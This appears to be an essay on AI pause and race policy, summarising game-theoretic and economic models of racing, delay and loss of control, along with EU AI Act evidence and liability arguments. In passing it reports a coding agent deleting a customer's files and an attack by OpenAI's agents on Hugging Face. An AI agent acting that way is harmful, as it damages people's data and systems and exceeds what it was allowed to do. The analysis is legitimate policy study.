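Many critics think verification would not matter, because each country would rather race whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when that is true of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

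In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than losing a race.

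Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to setting *W* at 1. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' equations to show which values of *C* lead to each stable outcome in that case, assuming little uncertainty about the technology.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
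| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | | Above 8.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | | 2.9 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 95% | | | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), the critics are right that two evenly matched states will race. If it is three times as bad, they could both race or both pause, depending on trust and diplomacy. With a smaller prize, the same states could both pause even if *C* is lower. When *W* is 0.7, *C* only has to exceed about 0.8.

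The bottom row contains the situation Trump fears, in which America stops and China carries on. In the model, the leader accepts this because, having begun with a 95% chance of winning, it still has an 81% chance if it pauses while the laggard races. That is plausible for a short delay to make a system safe, but much less so for a long moratorium, because the laggard would keep gaining while the leader waited. The model doesn't account for the length of the pause. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the race as a single decision and leave out the option of continuing with more attention to safety, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

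In this model, a government's choice depends on how bad it believes a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse, and cite the 2023 letter, American opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Most of this evidence comes from the West and is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a president who calls the danger a hoax, the model still predicts that both sides will race. The break-ins of 2026 have probably changed more minds in Washington and Beijing than the letters did, as the talks after Mythos suggest.

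### Europe as a test of heavy regulation

Opponents of regulation often point to Europe to show what strict rules do to an industry. Their best-known authority is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on Europe's competitiveness for the European Commission in September 2024. He found that the United States had produced about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017, and that close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to America. He also counted around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. Kasneci and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich summarise him as warning that excessive regulation, unclear enforcement and burdensome compliance drive AI talent and investment out of the EU.

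Europeans have had to wait for some products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Apple's AI features came to European iPhones in April 2025, about half a year after their American launch. Meta's assistant arrived about 18 months late, and Meta has withheld from EU-based companies open-weight models that process images.

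Google and Meta were in disputes about personal data under the GDPR, and Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. The AI Act was not the main cause of any of these delays. They show that European rules can keep products from customers for months, but they are weak evidence about the effects of safety rules for frontier models.

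Companies' responses to the AI Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are more direct evidence. The code sets out how a developer can show that it complies with the Act. After the Commission published it in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading developer left the European market over it.

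European companies were more worried about the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. That same month, over 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Draghi drew a similar distinction in September 2025, saying that the first rules had taken effect without major complications but that the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were clearer. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The EU has since revised the schedule for several of these rules in Regulation 2026/1744, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The EU thus delayed much of its regulation of applications, the kind LeCun prefers, while its rules for the largest models took effect on time.

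### Other explanations for Europe's position

Europe was behind in AI long before the AI Act. Google bought DeepMind, then Europe's most promising AI laboratory, in 2014. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The gap was already wide by 2021, so the Act cannot have caused it. The Act could still have helped keep the gap open, because investors may react to a law years before it applies. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, could have had the same effect.

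Europe also has much less capital. Kasneci and colleagues put annual venture capital investment in AI in the EU at about an eighth of the American level and half of the Chinese. They also note that Europe produces under 10% of the world's semiconductors and is short of computing power for training. According to Draghi's report, European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which is a serious handicap for data centre operators. European start-ups also have to deal with many languages and separate national company laws and tax systems to reach a market as large as America's.

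Britain offers a rough comparison, because it left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law. It attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The American population is about five times as large, so investment per person was nearly five times as high. Avoiding the AI Act has not been enough to raise British investment to the American level. But Britain kept most of the GDPR, so the comparison doesn't rule out European data protection law as a cause.

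*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the regulation took effect in May 2018. The number of European financing rounds and the amount of money raised both fell relative to American figures. This supports the claim that a strict European law can drive investment away, though the study concerns the collection of personal data and covers a short period.

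Nothing comparable exists for the AI Act. The closest attempt to use European data is a study of employment, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026). It scored 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024 on their AI policies, with one point for having the AI Act in force, and found no association between the score and employment growth. This is very weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because the Act entered into force in every EU country on the same day, leaving no member state without it for comparison, and the score also counts national AI strategies meant to promote the industry.

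Bertamini and colleagues also explain why investment figures are hard to use. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so one company's funding round can change a country's total for the year. If Mistral raised a few billion euros a few months later than planned, the money could count towards the next year, and the lower total for the earlier year could be mistaken for an effect of regulation. Better ways to study the AI Act would be to count new start-ups or, once there are enough developers, to compare those just above the compute threshold with those just below it. Even these studies would measure the effect of documentation, testing and possible fines, not a pause, because no European law has ever stopped a developer from training a larger model.

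## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk it reduces

Even a pause that every country observed would delay the benefits of better models. The innovation objection is strongest when the delay is measured in lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point six months later would mean about 3 million more deaths.

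Some gains from AI are already visible. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who didn't, and did 44% fewer readings. The same year, a drug designed by Insilico Medicine with AI improved lung capacity in a small trial on patients with pulmonary fibrosis, which is usually fatal. Both projects relied on specialised systems, so a halt to frontier training would not have affected them. It would delay general-purpose models, which now solve famous problems in mathematics, and any medical research they could do.

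A delay in drug discovery doesn't always delay treatment by as much. If companies already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test on patients, six months without new ones may postpone few treatments. If promising drugs are scarce, patients wait the full six months.

A delay can also slow the growth of knowledge. People learn what a technology is good for, and how it fails, partly by using it. If AI does a growing share of research, a delay also postpones the discoveries it would have made and the work that others would have built on them.

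### How much risk a delay has to remove

Suppose better AI would bring benefits worth *B* a year, and a delay of *d* years postpones them. Let *V* be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and *r* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The delay is worth its cost if

*rV* > *dB*

If *V* is 30 times *B*, a six-month delay breaks even when *r* is 0.5/30, or about 1.7 percentage points. The table gives the break-even value of *r* in other cases.

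| Delay | *V* = 10*B* | *V* = 30*B* | *V* = 100*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 year | 10 points | 3.3 points | 1 point |
| 5 years | 50 points | 17 points | 5 points |

For human extinction, *V* should probably be much larger than 30*B*. At a discount rate of 3.3%, a permanent stream of benefits is worth 30 times its annual value, so *V* = 30*B* counts only the future benefits of AI. Extinction would also destroy everything people have without AI. If that is worth ten times as much as AI's benefits, *V* is 330*B*, and a six-month delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.15 percentage points.

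The objection therefore depends on *r* being very small, and *r* can't be larger than the whole risk. Ng puts the chance of extinction at one in 10 million. Even if a delay removed all of that risk, it would be worth waiting only about 95 seconds when *V* is 30*B*. Counting smaller catastrophes would justify a longer wait, but probably not six months. Believing that AI is very dangerous is not enough to justify a pause, because *r* also depends on how much of the danger the pause would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks six months of safety research would remove a tenth of it has an *r* of two percentage points and should accept the delay, but they should reject it if they expect researchers to learn nothing in that time.

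The formula treats *V* as fixed, although people who discount the future heavily should use a smaller figure. It also ignores people who die during the delay from causes AI might have cured, and who would therefore miss the future the delay protects. Finally, it assumes that *r* is positive, but Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. Paperwork could displace real safety work. A pause that came too early could also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

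### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that it runs, and has a 1% chance a year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

*g*/*δ* > *v*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, where people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Since *g*/*δ* is 10, society should start. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If the risk were 2% a year, *g*/*δ* would be only 5 and society should never start.

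How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Economists measure this with a number called *γ*, which is higher when money loses its value faster.

| *γ* | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

Jones's figures also suggest that *V* is about 60*B*, because a year's delay would leave consumption about 10% lower from then on, while extinction would be a loss equivalent to six times consumption. A six-month delay would then break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

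Jones then considers a risk that society takes only once. With *γ* at 2, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even if AI made consumption infinite. But if AI also halved the death rate, they should accept 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, so longer lives can justify a much larger risk. The innovation claim is therefore much stronger when it is based on medical gains rather than income.

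Jones's models take the risk as given, so they help to decide whether to use AI but not when. He notes that waiting could be better if safety research lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) added that possibility to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After a programming error was corrected in August 2025, the results included cases in which a pause was best.

### Bostrom's optimal delay

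Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

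If safety research can reduce that chance, waiting may be better still. Each month of waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but some people die in that month who would have survived the launch and lived for centuries. Bostrom calculates how long to wait for different initial risks and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10% a year means the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
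|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable.

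The eight-month figure depends on Bostrom's questionable simplification that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right life expectancy but means that 2.5% of the population dies annually. At an initial risk of 20%, a year of waiting saves about two people in a hundred from a failed launch, but about two in a hundred who would have survived the launch die during that year, so the wait soon stops being worthwhile. The actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people's deaths are decades away. With that death rate, allowing for the population's ageing, the same calculation gives a wait of roughly ten years. At an initial risk of 5%, launching at once would still be best.

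In Bostrom's own variations, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, while assuming that life after superintelligence would be twice as good brings it back to zero. He also notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people.

His main practical conclusion is that developers should move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then wait briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after they have such a system, because they can then study it directly. The wait would be shorter if the system kept passing safety tests and longer if it kept failing them. This argument counts against a pause while models are still weak. It also gives some support to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early and that extra time is worth more now.

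Häggström's *Full speed ahead* called Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. The most important objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations, whose lives would make *V* far larger. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he does not claim it is correct to count only existing people, and that he treats this approach as one element of a more complex view.

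### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In the model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, some sectors can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none is coming, so the safest sectors should adopt first and the most dangerous ones last.

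In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a hidden danger would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years with no sign of danger, the estimated chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower in the second case because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A technology that improves quickly also brings most of its benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

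They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors for a time and let the others decide for themselves whether to use it. This is fairly close to LeCun's preference for regulating applications, although he would not want an application banned before anyone had shown it was harmful.

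The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, slow adoption leaves them ignorant for longer, as LeCun fears. But if they learn mainly from failures that they can't undo, learning through wider use means suffering more of those failures.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In its model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Once the company has scaled up the technology, nobody can scale it back down. The regulator sets a ceiling on how far the company may scale it up by each date, and adjusts later ceilings as evidence arrives.

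Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. A company stays below the ceiling only because it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon might. Since it cares less about the harm than the public does, the public gains from its caution too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later. Their result supports the kind of speed limit that Amodei wants, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. A regulator who thought the danger negligible would set a ceiling that never stopped anyone. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out competition.

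### When competition makes companies go too fast

Competition usually benefits customers by lowering prices and improving products, but it can also make companies develop a dangerous technology faster than they would like. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

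In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares the speed AI companies choose as rivals with the speed they would choose together. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their combined value, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

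The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, again from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model's contribution is to show why companies race. Suppose a month's delay by all of them would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risks added together. A racing company will accept its part of the delay only if the reduction is at least

*Ni* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *i* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, *i* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the reduction has to be about 0.083. Companies acting together would accept the delay for 0.0025, since they would lose only the discounting. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the market. The rest arises because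 a company that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together.

More companies make the race more dangerous in this model.

| Racing companies | Length of the period | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 15 months | 81% |

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk only a little. If one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

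Gan's results depend heavily on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. In the main case, an extra month of research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. If it removed none, even companies acting together would not slow down. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The common rule also serves only the companies' interests. Customers might want faster progress, while other people a catastrophe would harm might want more caution.

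Even if the companies in the model can wait no more than an extra year, the best common rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 47%. This 28-point reduction is more than eight times what a one-year delay needs to break even when *V* is 30*B*, so at that value the delay would still be worthwhile if Gan had overstated its benefit several times over.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, because none could get ahead. Ng and LeCun favour openness partly because it speeds up innovation, but in Gan's model complete openness among the leading companies would slow it. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and the model leaves out the help their publications give foreign rivals.

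In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two competing companies always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both eventually stop. They go no further than the point where a company would stop even if it could pull ahead of a rival that had already stopped. If each takes too long to learn whether the other has stopped, both may keep going for fear that the other has not, and the race can continue until disaster.

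The outcome also depends on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If both think this likely, they race to disaster. If both think it very unlikely, two rational companies almost certainly stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race. In this case, initial improvements in monitoring can make stopping less likely, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Only very fast monitoring makes it safe to stop first. Embedded evaluators might therefore do little to slow a race if their reports took months to reach rivals.

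In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on the race because it enters every competitor's calculation in the same way and cancels out. This is plausible for a company that expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous system anyway, because its own restraint would save nobody. It is much less plausible when one company's restraint leads others to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

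All these models concern competition to reach the next level of capability. Competition to sell existing AI systems more cheaply creates little of this danger, so a government could limit the race at the frontier while encouraging companies to compete on price.

### Customers, liability and engineering

Huang and Zuckerberg would leave each company to fix its own unsafe products, which Zuckerberg expects customers to reject anyway. This approach doesn't require rivals to reach an agreement or a regulator to predict how dangerous a model will be.

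Market pressure works well when the customer notices a fault and suffers from it. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will look for another supplier, and Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. Customers have much less reason to punish a developer for harm to others, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. The company would not willingly spend more than $10 billion to remove the danger. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but no insurer could cover the largest catastrophes.

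Better engineering reduces the risk, though companies may use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's computing power lowers the chance of a catastrophe in a race only from 75% to 54%, because the companies also increase their capability research. If they do the same safety research under a common speed limit, the chance is 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and controls but not speed, could lower the risk without slowing the race. Binder (2021) similarly warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers would accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

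Huang and Zuckerberg can fairly reply that the danger they doubt is built into these models as an assumption. If the chance of a catastrophe is tiny, fixing faults as they appear does less harm than slowing everyone down, but that approach fails if the first serious fault can't be repaired.

### Ways that regulation could help innovation

Regulation could also speed up innovation by making customers more willing to use a new technology. Suppose a bank gains $100,000 from a sound AI agent and loses $1 million from a faulty one, and can't tell them apart. If one agent in ten is faulty, the bank expects to lose $10,000 on each and buys none. If a reliable test reduced the share of faulty agents to one in a hundred, the bank would expect to gain $89,000 on each, and honest developers could sell to it.

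A private testing company might provide the same assurance, so this argument alone doesn't show that a government must. Evidence from drug regulation also weakens the case for regulation, since Peltzman concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness saved American patients much less than they lost by missing good new drugs. Regulation helps more when customers can't judge a product from experience, as when its faults are rare but disastrous.

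Common standards have a mixed record. In 1987 European governments reserved radio frequencies for a single digital mobile phone system, GSM. Manufacturers could sell the same equipment across the continent, and GSM became the most widely used system in the world. The United States let several systems compete. One of them, CDMA, spread more slowly but provided the basic technology for the next generation of networks, including Europe's. Because competition produced the better technology, even though the common standard spread faster, governments that standardise tests for frontier models should expect to revise them often.

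Preventing accidents may matter more than avoiding delay, because a serious AI accident could lead to much harsher restrictions on every developer than the rules that might have prevented it. Gene therapy suffered a setback after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. American regulators found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and stopped the university's other gene therapy trials. Investors lost interest in the field, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Technical problems explain much of the wait for approval, including leukaemia cases that later appeared among patients in a French trial. But stricter oversight of the Pennsylvania trial might have spared many researchers some of the damage.

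The broader evidence that regulation stimulates innovation comes mostly from environmental law. The economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with pollution rules rose, but did not produce more patents. Companies may have put the extra money into meeting the rules rather than into inventions they could sell. Such spending could still be useful in frontier AI if the rules led developers to find better ways of containing and testing their agents.
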